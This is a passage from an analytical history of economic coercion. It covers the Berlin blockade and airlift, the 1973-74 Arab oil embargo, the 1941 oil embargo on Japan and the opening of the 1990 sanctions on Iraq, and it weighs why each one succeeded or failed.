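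Planners also reduced the amount of cargo Berlin needed. They sent flour and coal instead of bread, since 30 percent of a loaf is water. Dried potatoes weighed a fifth as much as fresh ones. Real coffee took up less cargo space than the fuel needed to make a substitute in Berlin. Berliners ate a lot of dried food, had electricity for only about four hours a day, and cut down trees for firewood. A mild winter helped. Factories were harder to keep going than households, and the Western powers worried most about the lack of materials for industry and construction.

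### What came in by land

The Soviet Union never sealed off West Berlin. *The Incomplete Blockade*, an article by the historian William Stivers, describes how the Soviet zone supplied the western sectors. Railways and canals crossed back and forth between the sectors, so a trader could list a destination in the Soviet zone on a cargo's papers and unload it in the west. Miller reports that American intelligence recorded large deliveries of food, firewood, coal and building materials in August 1948, and further deliveries well into October.

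Ordinary Berliners brought in food themselves by taking the train to the end of the line, sometimes with a bicycle, and buying potatoes and vegetables in the villages beyond. According to Müller-Toovey and colleagues, East German railway police counted 420,000 such trips in the first weeks of October alone and confiscated 7,000 tons of food. Even so, an estimated 73,000 tons reached West Berlin from the surrounding countryside between July and October. Estimates of all goods from the Soviet zone during the whole blockade run to nearly half a million tons.

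West Berliners could also get rations legally by registering in the east, but few did. Origins' *The Berlin Airlift* reports that 21,000 registered in the first two weeks and that the number peaked at 103,000, about 5 percent of the population, in March 1949. Some of the rest doubted that the Soviet Union could deliver what it promised, some objected on principle, and others had enough from the airlift or the black market.

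Goods got through the blockade partly because the Soviet zone needed the trade. Its factories depended on parts and materials from the west, and the Soviet authorities sold textiles and luxury goods there to earn the more valuable western currency. Closing the boundary inside Berlin would also have been very hard, because about 80,000 Germans crossed it every day to work or do business, by the estimate of Frank Howley, the American commander in the city. That was too many for Soviet guards to search. The authorities did not extend their checks to private vehicles until October 1948, and East Berlin's police set up effective roadblocks only in February 1949. People could cross on foot or by bicycle throughout.

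The quantities involved don't support the argument, now made by some writers, that the blockade hardly existed. Publishers Weekly's review of *Sweet Victory*, a 2025 book by the historian Joseph Pearson, quotes his view that "In effect, there was no blockade." The 73,000 tons from the countryside come to about 600 tons a day, against a ration of 1,500 tons. But two-thirds of it was potatoes and other vegetables, mostly fresh, and the ration counted these at their dried weight. If all of them shrank to a fifth of their weight, as potatoes did, the daily total would be nearer 280 tons, or under a fifth of the ration. Black-market trade from East Berlin would add to this, and some estimates put the Soviet zone's share of West Berlin's food as high as a third. Coal is a bigger problem for Pearson's claim, because it made up two-thirds of the air cargo and people could not carry that much home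 by train and bicycle. A. L. (2026), reviewing Pearson's work for the magazine *History of War*, reports that Pearson too considers the airlift critical to sustaining the western sectors.

Supplies by land probably mattered most in the summer and early autumn of 1948, when the airlift was still short of its target or only just meeting it. By the time the roadblocks became effective, aircraft were delivering 5,500 to 8,000 tons a day.

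West Berliners would probably not have starved without the airlift, because the Soviet Union had offered to feed them. But they would then have depended on the Soviets for food and fuel, which would have made the Western powers' position in the city very hard to maintain. The airlift may therefore have done more to preserve that position than to prevent famine. It also let the Western governments hold out for as long as they were willing to pay for the flights, and their planners considered how to keep going until 1952.

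### Why Soviet forces did not stop the aircraft

Unarmed transports flying along a fixed route at fixed intervals were easy targets, and Miller judges that Soviet forces could easily have halted the airlift just by interfering with its radio and radar. Soviet fighters flew close to the transports, and searchlight crews tried to dazzle the pilots. An American report listed 733 incidents in the corridors between August 1948 and August 1949, but Soviet forces did not shoot down any aircraft.

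The written agreement on the corridors was one reason the Soviet Union held back in the air. On the ground, it could close a bridge for "repairs" and leave the Western powers to decide whether to force their way across. It had no equivalent in the air, where a transport would keep going unless someone attacked it or disrupted its navigation. An attack would have broken an agreement the Soviet Union had signed and made it the first to shoot. It had already seen how the Americans might respond. When a Soviet fighter collided with a British airliner near Gatow in April 1948, killing everyone on both aircraft, Clay considered giving American transports a fighter escort.

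Stalin did not want a war with the United States, which was then the only country with atomic bombs. To strengthen the deterrent, Truman approved sending B-29 bombers to Europe, and about sixty landed in Britain in mid-July. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but none of these aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. Historians do not know whether Soviet leaders knew this. The Soviet Politburo's only known military discussion of the crisis, about defence against air attack, took place on 30 June, more than two weeks before the bombers arrived. This suggests that the American nuclear monopoly worried Soviet leaders more than the deployment did.

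Miller adds that Soviet leaders saw no need to interfere because they expected the airlift to fail. This is convincing for 1948, but it cannot explain their restraint in the spring of 1949, when the airlift had lasted through the winter and was still growing. By then they knew that the open air corridors were defeating the blockade, and fear of war best explains why they still did not close them.

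If Soviet forces had attacked the transports or jammed their equipment, Tunner's efficiency would have mattered little, and the Western governments would have had to choose between leaving Berlin and fighting for access to it. The Western governments were also cautious about using force. Clay's staff planned a convoy that would carry 1,000 tons a day, but the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it impractical, and neither Britain nor France would support it until diplomacy had failed. Former Soviet officers later said that they would have regarded the convoy as an invasion and might well have fired on it.

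### The counter-blockade and the settlement

The Western powers cut off supplies in return. When the Soviet authorities stopped milk deliveries to the western sectors on 24 June, the Americans stopped sending meat east, and the milk deliveries soon resumed. The Western powers then restricted trade with the whole Soviet zone, including the coal and steel its industry relied on. On 28 June, East German industrial officials warned Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the Soviet military governor, that factories in the zone would soon stop without western materials and parts. Miller's account suggests that the warning shocked him.

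By December the correspondent Bill Downs was reporting economic trouble in the Soviet zone, in a CBS broadcast from Berlin later published as *1948. Signs of Economic Difficulty Reported in the Soviet Zone* (2017). Miller considers the damage severe, and Origins counts the zone's dependence on western goods among the reasons the Soviet Union negotiated. But an essay in Müller-Toovey and colleagues' collection argues that the counter-blockade had little impact because it worked only in Berlin. That essay is mainly about how households got their supplies, while the stronger evidence of harm concerns factories, which could not replace steel or machine parts on the black market.

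The Soviet Union came closest to winning a concession through the blockade in August 1948, before it was clear that the airlift would work. In talks in Moscow, Western diplomats were willing to accept the Soviet zone's currency as the only one in Berlin if all four powers controlled it jointly. Stalin held out for more because he expected his position to improve with time. By November the airlift was succeeding, and the Western powers were refusing to negotiate under pressure from the blockade.

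In an interview early in 1949, Stalin dropped the demand about the currency. Philip Jessup and Yakov Malik, the American and Soviet representatives at the United Nations, then met eight times between 15 February and 3 May. They agreed that both sides would lift their restrictions on 12 May and that the four powers' foreign ministers would meet in Paris on 23 May to discuss Germany.

The Western powers kept their sectors, their currency and their plan for a West German state, which was founded on the day the Paris conference opened. The Soviet Union got renewed trade with the west and the conference, which let it retreat without open humiliation. It also kept control of East Berlin, where the communists had set up a separate city government during the blockade. Otherwise its position had worsened. The United States, Canada and ten European countries had signed the North Atlantic Treaty in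 April, and many West Berliners had come to see the Western occupiers as protectors.

The counter-blockade was arguably a successful use of coercion, since the Soviet Union lifted its own blockade and regained western trade in return. But by the spring of 1949 the airlift had left the Soviet Union with little to gain from continuing, which explains the settlement at least as well. The Western powers kept up the airlift until the autumn to build a reserve in case the Soviet Union closed the roads again.

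## The Arab oil embargo of 1973 and 1974

Unlike the Soviet Union, which could close the roads and railways into West Berlin, the Arab oil exporters who tried to coerce Western governments in October 1973 did not control their targets' borders, and other oil exporters did not join them. Yet oil prices quadrupled within months, several governments came close to panic, and the oil cut-off seemed to have worked. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1974 that whoever ruled the oil fields potentially ruled Europe and Japan. The political scientist Roy Licklider tested that view in *The Power of Oil* (1988) by examining five countries' policies towards Israel, and found that the cut-off had hardly changed them.

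### Three measures at once

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to regain territory they had lost in the 1967 war. Over the next two weeks, oil exporters raised the price of oil, cut total production and stopped selling to particular countries. The exporters who raised the price were not all the same as those who cut production, and their reasons differed, though people often call all three measures "the oil embargo".

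On 16 October 1973, before the embargo, six Persian Gulf states, including non-Arab Iran, raised the price of crude oil by 70 percent. They had been arguing with the oil companies about money since before the war, and they attached no political demand to the increase. After another rise, the official price of Saudi crude reached $11.65 a barrel in January 1974. Crescentini (2024), in *Energy as Weapon*, puts it at $2.90 before the crisis.

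On 17 October 1973, the Arab exporters' oil ministers, except Iraq's, agreed to cut production. Under their resolution, published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, each country would reduce its output by at least 5 percent a month until "the international community compels Israel to relinquish our occupied territories", or until its own economy could bear no further cuts. Countries that actively helped the Arabs would keep their usual supplies. In early November the ministers increased the cut to 25 percent of September's output.

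The embargo on specific countries began on 19 October, when President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel. Libya banned oil exports to the United States that day, and Saudi Arabia and several others did the same within two days. Algeria banned oil exports to the Netherlands on 21 October, and other Arab exporters followed. In November they extended the embargo to Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia.

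Israel occupied the land, but other countries were losing the oil. The Dutch and Japanese governments could change what they said about Israel or how they dealt with it, but they could not make it withdraw. Only the United States, Israel's main arms supplier, had much chance of doing that.

Estimates of the shortage differ. Brookings' *The 1967 War and the “oil weapon”* puts the net loss by December at 4.4 million barrels a day, which was 14 percent of internationally traded oil and about 8 percent of world oil consumption. The economist Joel Darmstadter, writing in the magazine Resources, argues that the exporters' output barely changed during the war and for some time afterwards. Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* (2005) reports a 30 percent fall in Saudi and Kuwaiti production. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the deepest cuts lasted only about two months and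 figures averaged over a longer period would hide much of them.

### Why an embargo on one buyer fails

Suppose that a buyer uses 10 barrels of oil a day, 6 of them from Arab exporters, and those exporters stop selling to it. They still want to sell the 6 barrels, so other buyers take them and give up 6 barrels of non-Arab oil, which go to the embargoed buyer. Everyone has as much oil as before, though some of it travels further.

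If the Arab exporters then cut production by a quarter, to 30 barrels, the world has only 90. When the oil companies share the loss equally, the result is as follows:

| Barrels a day | Before | Embargo only | Embargo and 25% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab oil to the embargoed buyer | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other oil to the embargoed buyer | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| **Embargoed buyer's total** | **10** | **10** | **9** |
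| **Everyone else's total** | **90** | **90** | **81** |

The embargoed buyer loses a tenth of its oil, but so do buyers friendly to the exporters. To hurt only the embargoed buyer, the exporters would have to stop anyone else from supplying it, either by controlling their oil after they have sold it or by persuading rival exporters to join the embargo. They could also embargo so many buyers that the 60 barrels of non-Arab oil would not meet those buyers' needs.

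In 1973 a few large oil companies reshuffled oil supplies among countries. According to Sampson's *The Reckoning*, they had to enforce the embargo or risk losing their rights to produce oil in Arab countries, but they also had to satisfy customers all over the world. They obeyed the exporters' instructions about Arab oil and made up the difference with oil from elsewhere. Time's *The Netherlands*, a report from the spring of 1974, describes Iranian and Nigerian oil originally meant for countries such as Britain and France arriving in Rotterdam, while the Dutch share of Arab oil went to other ports.

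The United States seems to have fared much like everyone else. According to Crescentini, its imports of crude oil fell by a third between October 1973 and March 1974, but the country still produced most of its own oil. It used about 17 million barrels a day, so the 1.3 million it lost came to between 7 and 8 percent of its consumption, close to the shortfall for the world as a whole.

Arab exporters had tried an embargo before, in June 1967, when Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Libya and Algeria stopped selling to the United States, Britain and West Germany. The companies redirected oil in the same way, and the market never lost more than 1.5 million barrels a day. American producers had spare capacity and supplied about 1 million of those barrels, and Venezuela and Iran supplied the rest. Brookings concludes that the exporters, who gave up a great deal of revenue, suffered most.

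By 1973 the United States no longer had spare oil production capacity. Its demand had grown so fast that net imports rose from 22 percent of its oil in 1965 to 37 percent in 1973. Oil companies could still spread a shortage among countries by redirecting tankers, but no producer outside the Arab group could supply enough extra oil to end it.

Britain did suffer in 1967, when the war also closed the Suez Canal. Licklider links that year's disruption to the devaluation of the pound five months later, and the devaluation to Britain's decision to withdraw its forces from east of Suez. That decision was a bigger change of policy than any Britain made in 1973, but it was not the exporters' aim in imposing the embargo.

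### The Netherlands under embargo

The Dutch case is a good test of a selective embargo because the Netherlands looked exposed. It bought about a third of its imported oil from Saudi Arabia and stayed under embargo for more than eight months. It had also given the exporters a grievance by secretly sending Israel ammunition and spare parts. Hellema, Wiebes and Witte (2004) reconstructed what happened in *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis*, using government archives that included many files that were still classified.

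Dutch officials thought oil supplies might fall by 40 to 50 percent. On 1 December the prime minister, Joop den Uyl, told television viewers that the world they had known before the crisis would never return. The government banned Sunday driving and later rationed petrol for three weeks.

Oil deliveries to Rotterdam dropped sharply in December, but by the end of January they were back above 80 percent of the previous year's level. The Netherlands then had 20 percent more oil in stock than a year earlier, because refining and consumption had fallen too. In March stocks were as much as 30 percent higher, and in April deliveries were almost normal. Hellema and colleagues judge the rationing unnecessary. They find that supplies dipped most in Belgium and, to a lesser degree, in France and Britain, although the exporters treated the latter two as friends.

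The oil companies, above all Shell and BP, saved the Dutch by spreading the shortage across their European customers. The Netherlands' partners in the European Community refused to share oil, and Britain pressed the companies to abandon the Dutch. But the Dutch had a chokepoint of their own, because their neighbours relied on them for natural gas. According to Licklider, a Dutch threat to stop gas exports helped change the partners' minds in late November.

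Rotterdam's position also made the embargo awkward to enforce. In 1973 the Netherlands passed on more than 1.2 million barrels of crude oil a day to the rest of Western Europe, mostly to West Germany and Belgium. Closing the port completely would have hurt countries whose support the exporters wanted, so in December they agreed to let Belgium's oil through.

Some exporters hardly tried to enforce the embargo. Kuwait's oil minister said his country could not control where a tanker went once at sea, and did not mind evasion as long as people were discreet. Middlemen, some of them arms dealers, offered the Dutch large quantities of oil. One offer, of 2 to 5 million tons, came from a brother-in-law of Saddam Hussein, then one of Iraq's leaders. The Dutch considered these offers unreliable and did not take them up, though they would probably have looked harder at them if they had been desperate.

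King Faisal of Saudi Arabia set out his terms to a Dutch envoy on 15 November. The Netherlands had to condemn Israeli aggression publicly, demand complete Israeli withdrawal and support the rights of the Palestinians. Max van der Stoel, the foreign minister, would not issue such a statement. In March 1974 his officials offered him three options. The Dutch could let Algeria publish its own account of their position and not deny it, publish an account themselves, or wait, which the officials called "sweating it out". He chose to wait because he expected any concession to bring further demands, perhaps about Jerusalem.

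Van der Stoel also believed that the exporters had planned the embargo before the war to put pressure on all of Western Europe through Rotterdam. If so, a change in Dutch policy would not have ended it. In terms of the decision rule, the embargo was doing little harm, and he saw little assurance that yielding would stop it. His doubts turned out to be reasonable. By the spring Algeria wanted to lift the embargo, but Saudi Arabia kept it going, partly to block planned talks between the European Community and the Arab states. The exporters ended it on 10 July.

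The Dutch were a little less firm than this suggests. Hellema and colleagues note that in a later letter to Faisal the government conceded almost as much as West Germany, whose concessions it had criticised.

### What Europe and Japan conceded

On 6 November the nine governments of the European Community, including the Dutch, jointly declared that Israel needed "to end the territorial occupation which it has maintained since the conflict of 1967" and that a peace settlement had to take account of the legitimate rights of the Palestinians. They left open whether Israel had to give up all the land. Diplomats had argued about this since 1967, because that year's United Nations resolution called for withdrawal from "territories" in its English text and from "the territories" in its French one. On 18 November the Arab ministers rewarded the Community by exempting every member except the Netherlands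 from the next 5 percent cut.

Opposition politicians in The Hague complained that the government had changed its policy and would not admit it. Licklider thinks the Dutch would almost certainly have reached the same position anyway. Van der Stoel had recommended something very similar in 1972, and the Netherlands had voted for a comparable United Nations resolution that year. But the declaration came only a day after the exporters met about the 25 percent cut. Oil probably explains the timing of the nine governments' declaration, and why they managed to agree on it, better than it explains the content.

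Japan was more vulnerable, because oil supplied about four-fifths of its energy and three-quarters of its imported oil came from the Gulf. It made a statement much like the Community's on the same day, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait classed Japan as unfriendly the next day, and it did not get the exemption of 18 November. On 22 November it went further, calling for Israel to leave all the territories taken in 1967, endorsing Palestinian self-determination, and threatening to reconsider its policy towards Israel. It also promised Arab countries aid estimated at up to $3.3 billion. The exporters declared Japan friendly on 25 December.

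This is fairly good evidence of coercion, since Japan tried one statement, found it was not enough, and made a stronger one. But the exporters had reportedly asked Japan to end diplomatic relations and all trade with Israel, give the Arabs military help and put pressure on the United States. Japan kept both its relations and its trade and sent no arms, and Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, does not seem to have found Japanese pressure significant. Japan never carried out its threat to reconsider, and many of its promises of aid seem to have gone unfulfilled.

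The only shift Licklider counts as potentially more than words was the refusal of European governments to let American aircraft use their bases to carry arms to Israel. The Americans flew through the Azores instead. The airlift began on 14 October, three days before the exporters agreed to cut production, so any early refusals must have reflected fear of a cut-off or other motives rather than actual shortages.

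Licklider explains the small concessions by looking at who made the decisions. In the five countries he studied, no prominent politician changed position on Israel during the crisis. Business groups pressed for a more pro-Arab policy with little effect, and no major party attacked its government for bringing on the shortage or giving in to it. No elections were imminent, so the public could not quickly punish its leaders.

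### Whether the embargo moved Washington

Before the war, the American government was in no hurry to settle the dispute because it thought time was on Israel's side. Afterwards, Kissinger spent months negotiating agreements to move the opposing armies apart. Israel agreed in January 1974 to pull back from parts of the Sinai peninsula and reached a similar agreement with Syria in May. If the oil embargo caused this effort, it achieved something more substantial than statements.

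A U.S. State Department history gives that view some support. It describes parallel negotiations with the exporters over ending the embargo and with Israel, Egypt and Syria over the withdrawals, and finds that the promise of an Israeli-Syrian settlement was enough to get the embargo lifted. Origins' *The Yom Kippur War and the OPEC Oil Embargo* adds that Kissinger told Saudi Arabia in mid-March that the United States was ready to supply it with new weapons.

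Licklider argues that American policy would probably have been much the same without the embargo. Long before 1973, Washington had favoured a negotiated settlement that kept the Soviet Union out. Its main worry was a clash between the superpowers, and in late October it put its forces on nuclear alert after the Soviet Union threatened to intervene. Kissinger also controlled the negotiations so completely that officials and business groups more concerned about oil had little say.

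On 19 March, the day after the exporters lifted the embargo, Kissinger (1974), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Nixon that an embargo could not speed up the preparatory work or the decisions each agreement needed. His claim is not neutral evidence, because the memorandum is mostly about how to keep Arab governments from thinking that the embargo had worked.

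Kissinger kept negotiating after the oil was flowing again. He finished the Syrian agreement in May and arranged a further Israeli withdrawal in Sinai in 1975. He would have had less reason to do so if his main aim had been to get the oil back. The exporters had reserved the right to a June review of their decision to lift the embargo, but the memorandum records that friendly Arab governments had promised to ignore or block it. The war therefore explains the American effort better than the embargo does, though the embargo may have added some urgency that winter.

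The exporters kept reducing their demands for lifting the embargo. In October they had demanded Israeli withdrawal. On 8 December they offered to lift the embargo on the United States once Israel began to carry out a signed timetable for leaving all the territories, including Jerusalem, with an American guarantee. On 18 March they lifted it without a timetable, over the objections of Syria and Libya. The embargo failed by Pape's test, since Israel still held most of the land and the United States was still arming it.

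### Gains, fears and defences

The exporters could have kept up the cut for a long time because it raised their income. Financial losses therefore do not explain why they stopped. Their 1967 embargo had cost them revenue, but in 1973 they sold about a quarter less oil at four times the price, which would roughly triple their income.

According to the Oil & Gas Journal, the Saudis also feared that high prices would ruin Western Europe's economies and strengthen the Communist countries. They worried that consumers would retaliate, perhaps with force, or develop technology that made oil obsolete, and that some exporters would cheat by selling more than they had agreed. Iraq was already acting largely on its own. It wanted the others to nationalise Western oil companies and withdraw their money from Western banks, and when they refused, it walked out. It then announced its own embargo and raised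 its production by 36,000 barrels a day.

The exporters also disagreed about what the cut-off was for. Faisal was angry about American support for Israel, but he also resented that the United States sold advanced weapons to Iran when Arab states could not get them. His oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, told the Dutch envoy that the other Arab countries were dragging Saudi Arabia along. A target country could not easily tell which demands mattered, or who had the authority to promise relief.

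The price rise did much more damage than the embargo. Production cuts and the panic buying that followed helped to push the price up. American output stagnated between 1973 and 1975, while unemployment rose from 4.9 to 8.5 percent. Britain's economy shrank by 2.5 percent in 1974, although the Arab exporters officially classed it as a friend. A miners' strike had added to its troubles. Resources attributes the queues at American petrol stations, some of the best-known hardship of the period, partly to domestic price controls, which gave American producers no reason to pump more.

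But a country could not lower the price it paid for oil by changing its policy towards Israel. Friendly and hostile countries paid the same high price, which outlasted the embargo. Most of the economic damage of 1973 and 1974 therefore gave governments no reason to comply. The exporters may have gained more influence from their new wealth than from the shortage. Western governments moved closer to the Arab position over the following years, which Licklider attributes largely to the Arab states' importance as customers.

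In November 1974 most of the large consuming countries, but not France, founded the International Energy Agency to make another cut-off less effective. Under its emergency programme, each member had to hold oil stocks in proportion to its imports. If supplies to the group fell by 7 percent, all members had to reduce consumption and share the remaining oil according to a formula. Many Western countries already held stocks, about 90 days' worth in the Dutch case, but they had no binding agreement to share. The programme committed governments to share oil, as the companies had done for the Netherlands in 1973. Members released emergency stocks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and again during the Hormuz crisis of 2026.

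Consumers also replaced oil or used less of it. Power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy, while cars and household appliances became more efficient, so each unit of economic output required less oil. Forecasters at the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, had expected Western Europe's oil use to grow by almost half between 1973 and 1980, but it fell. A second price shock in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, strengthened the trend. High prices also funded new oil fields in the North Sea, Alaska, Angola and Malaysia, and the extra supply helped cause the price to collapse in the mid-1980s.

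## Near-total cut-offs of Japan in 1941 and Iraq from 1990

Germany bought food through its neutral neighbours, West Berliners traded with the Soviet zone, and Iranian oil reached Rotterdam in 1974. A supporter of cut-offs could therefore argue that they fail only because they leak. The decision rule partly supports this argument, since stopping every leak and removing every substitute maximises the target's losses. Few holders have come close to doing that. The United States came close in 1941, when it stopped selling oil to Japan and the British and Dutch joined in. So did the United Nations in August 1990, when nearly every country stopped trading with Iraq. Japan attacked the United States four months after the oil cut-off, and Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an army drove it out.

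### How a freeze on dollars became an oil embargo

Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931 and began a much larger war against China in 1937. In September 1940 it allied itself with Germany and Italy. The United States supported the Chinese government, and from the summer of 1940 it stopped selling Japan one war material after another, including aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper.

The United States went on selling other kinds of oil. According to Jeffrey Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, which produced 63 percent of the world's supply. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced only 3 percent but were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

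American officials knew that an embargo might lead Japan to seize the Dutch oil fields. On 24 July 1941, as Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina, a French colony within reach of those fields, President Roosevelt met the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (Welles, 1941) records Roosevelt telling him that the United States had allowed oil exports to Japan for two years so as not to give it a reason or a pretext to take the Indies. If Japan now withdrew from Indochina, Roosevelt would try to have the other powers declare the colony neutral, like Switzerland. Nomura answered that the need to save face would make this very difficult.

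Two days later Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. The White House (1941) said the order brought "all financial and import and export trade transactions" involving Japanese interests under government control. A Japanese importer now needed a licence from the State Department to ship oil and a permit from the Treasury to pay for it with frozen dollars. Roosevelt told a cabinet colleague that the order was a noose around Japan's neck, which he would "jerk now and then". Letting Japan buy some oil would leave it with something to lose, an approach close to Schelling's advice that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve.

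Roosevelt's officials enforced the freeze on Japanese money strictly from the start. On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) set out a procedure that would release money for oil only where the importer already had an export licence. This allowed sales in principle, but Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who had favoured harsh sanctions for years, and like-minded officials turned down every request. Japan could not easily pay in gold either. Edward Miller explains in *Bankrupting the Enemy* that the freeze stopped it from selling gold to the US Treasury, the only open gold market left. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese money, and Lehmann (2009) finds that no oil left the United States or the Indies for Japan after 5 August. Record estimates that Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade in total.

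Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant the asset freeze to stop all oil shipments to Japan. 안 (2024), in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지*, a Korean study of how the freeze became an embargo, describes two widely accepted accounts in which Roosevelt wanted some oil to keep flowing. Irvine Anderson blames bureaucratic confusion for the stoppage, while Jonathan Utley blames Acheson for acting on his own authority. Lehmann thinks Roosevelt intended a full embargo and hid it behind paperwork so that Japan would burn through its reserves before reacting. Roosevelt certainly came to accept the embargo, since he did not restart shipments after discovering in August that they had all stopped. By then the United States could threaten Japan with little further economic harm.

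### Why a shrinking stock favoured an early attack

Japan had few substitutes. It got a little oil from the Soviet half of Sakhalin and had tried to make synthetic oil from coal. An American survey after the war judged that the synthetic oil programme had used more labour and materials than it was worth. Japan relied mostly on oil it had stored in earlier years.

Estimates of how long the stock would last depended on what they included. Record estimates 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and much less if Japan fought a major campaign. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), dated three days after the freeze, left out fuel already issued to the armed forces and compared the rest with what military operations would need. It found about four months' worth of first-class crude oil, two and a half months of ordinary gasoline, six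 weeks of heavy oil and ten days of light oil. In September the board's director, Teiichi Suzuki, told a conference before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even under strict limits on civilian use, but in November Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, expected the armed forces to have no petroleum in two years.

Under the decision rule, a target either yields or holds out. Japan could also seize oil, and it had a reason to do so early. Suppose a country has enough oil for 24 months at its peacetime rate and would burn it twice as fast in a war. If it attacks at once, it can fight for 12 months before it needs captured oil. If it waits a year, it can fight for only six, and after two years it cannot fight at all. Waiting makes sense only if the country expects to recover its supply by negotiation or its enemy to weaken faster than it does.

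In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) told the same September meeting that Japan's oil was dwindling daily while the Americans were arming so fast that by late 1942 Japan would find them hard to oppose. He did not promise victory, saying that Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will, and that it least wanted a long war. He said its best hope was to seize the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia at the start of the war and hold them. He also asked the meeting to make every effort to avoid war.

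According to the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" against the United States, Britain and the Netherlands if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October. The leaders then hesitated for longer than they had planned. On 12 October, according to the Japanese archive JACAR, War Minister Tojo saw no prospect of a settlement. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe, who had proposed a personal meeting with Roosevelt, resigned within days. Russett (1972), in *No Clear and Present Danger*, maintains that even Tojo's new government was looking for a way out. That government let its deadline slip from 25 to 30 November.

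American officials who favoured the embargo did not expect it to lead Japan to attack the United States. Acheson thought "no rational Japanese" could expect such an attack to bring anything but disaster. In *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, Bacon explained that the State Department had waited so long to act because the army and navy were not ready to fight in two oceans, and other oil producers would not join an embargo unless the United States promised them military help. But Germany had now invaded the Soviet Union, which left Japan open to attack from all sides if it started a Pacific war. Bacon therefore thought Japan was less likely, for the time being, to respond to an embargo by moving promptly against the Indies.

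Acheson and several Japanese leaders were right that the war would end in disaster for Japan. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that Japan had little chance of winning a long war. But the leaders were choosing between a war they would probably lose and a steady loss of the power to fight at all. The American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, warned in early November that Japan might risk "national hara kiri" rather than give way to foreign pressure.

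### The American demand over China

In its note of 26 November, the United States asked Japan to withdraw all its armed forces and police from China and Indochina. It also wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany, and in return it would resume trade. The United States had never recognised Japan's puppet state in Manchuria, so Japanese leaders feared that they would have to give up Manchuria as well. Yoshimichi Hara, head of the emperor's Privy Council, said that yielding would throw away the gains from Japan's earlier wars with China and Russia and from its seizure of Manchuria.

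The men who would have had to agree to withdraw from China also had personal reasons to refuse. The army owed its influence in Japanese politics to its position in China, and Tojo feared that extremists in the army would revolt if Japan made a concession there. Nationalists had murdered several politicians in the 1930s for being too conciliatory towards foreigners. The navy cared less about China and, in Russett's judgement, might have accepted a withdrawal in exchange for fuel. It would not accept an indefinite embargo with no decision either way.

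Japan also had little assurance that American demands would end if it withdrew. It would again depend on American oil, and the United States could use the same threat to demand Korea or Taiwan next. Japan had built its empire partly to escape its dependence on that oil.

In November, Japan's leaders offered a smaller concession. They would move their troops out of southern Indochina, whose occupation had prompted the freeze, in return for oil and access to the resources of the Indies. The embargo might therefore have reversed that occupation if the United States had asked for nothing more. But American officials had good reason to distrust the offer, because they had been reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages, which described plans for a southern advance even while Japanese envoys negotiated.

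### Whether the embargo caused the attack

Russett argues that Japan would not have attacked Pearl Harbor "but for" the American, British and Dutch embargo. Record accepts that the threat of economic ruin helped drive Japan to war, but he calls Japan's aggression the root cause and thinks that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941.

The best evidence that Japan was already heading for war before the freeze is the imperial conference of 2 July 1941, more than three weeks earlier, which decided to press on into Southeast Asia despite a high risk of war with the United States. But the conference accepted that risk without deciding to fight, and Japanese leaders thought it less likely than not that the United States would respond to the occupation of southern Indochina with sanctions. Two months later, with the embargo in force, they set a date by which they would choose war if talks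 about trade and oil failed. Those talks would have been pointless if they had already decided to fight.

Japan could have seized the Dutch oil without attacking the United States. But its planners assumed that the Americans would fight for the British and Dutch colonies anyway, and that the American fleet could cut the sea route from the Indies to Japan. For most of 1941, Roosevelt was unsure that Congress would support such a war, until the attack on Pearl Harbor removed that doubt.

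The embargo probably explains why Japan attacked in December 1941, while Japan's expansion explains why the two countries were in conflict and why Japan refused the American terms. Without an embargo, Japan might have waited until the United States was too strong to attack, as Nagano feared. The United States would have had no comparable demand if Japan had not been at war in China. The embargo leaked very little and affected the supply Japan's leaders cared about most, but it did not make them submit. It may still have helped to defeat them. Lehmann points out that Japan lost some of its capacity to fight with every month of delay, and that by 1943 fuel shortages were limiting the range of many of its forces. By then American forces were also attacking the tankers from the Indies.

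### Sanctions on Iraq and the invasion of Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, apart from medicine and, in some circumstances, food. Iraq earned nearly all its foreign currency from oil, which it exported through pipelines across Turkey and Saudi Arabia and by tanker through the Gulf. Both neighbours closed the pipelines and foreign warships stopped the tankers, so legal exports almost ceased.

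MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) lists the features that make embargoes most harmful to civilians' health, and the embargo on Iraq had nearly all of them. Many countries took part, the ban came suddenly and covered almost everything, and a war followed. Iraq also imported about 70 percent of its food. MERIP reports that national output per head fell from around $3,500 to under $700, partly because of wartime bombing. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, estimates that Iraq lost about half its pre-war output, far more than any other country had lost to sanctions in the twentieth century.

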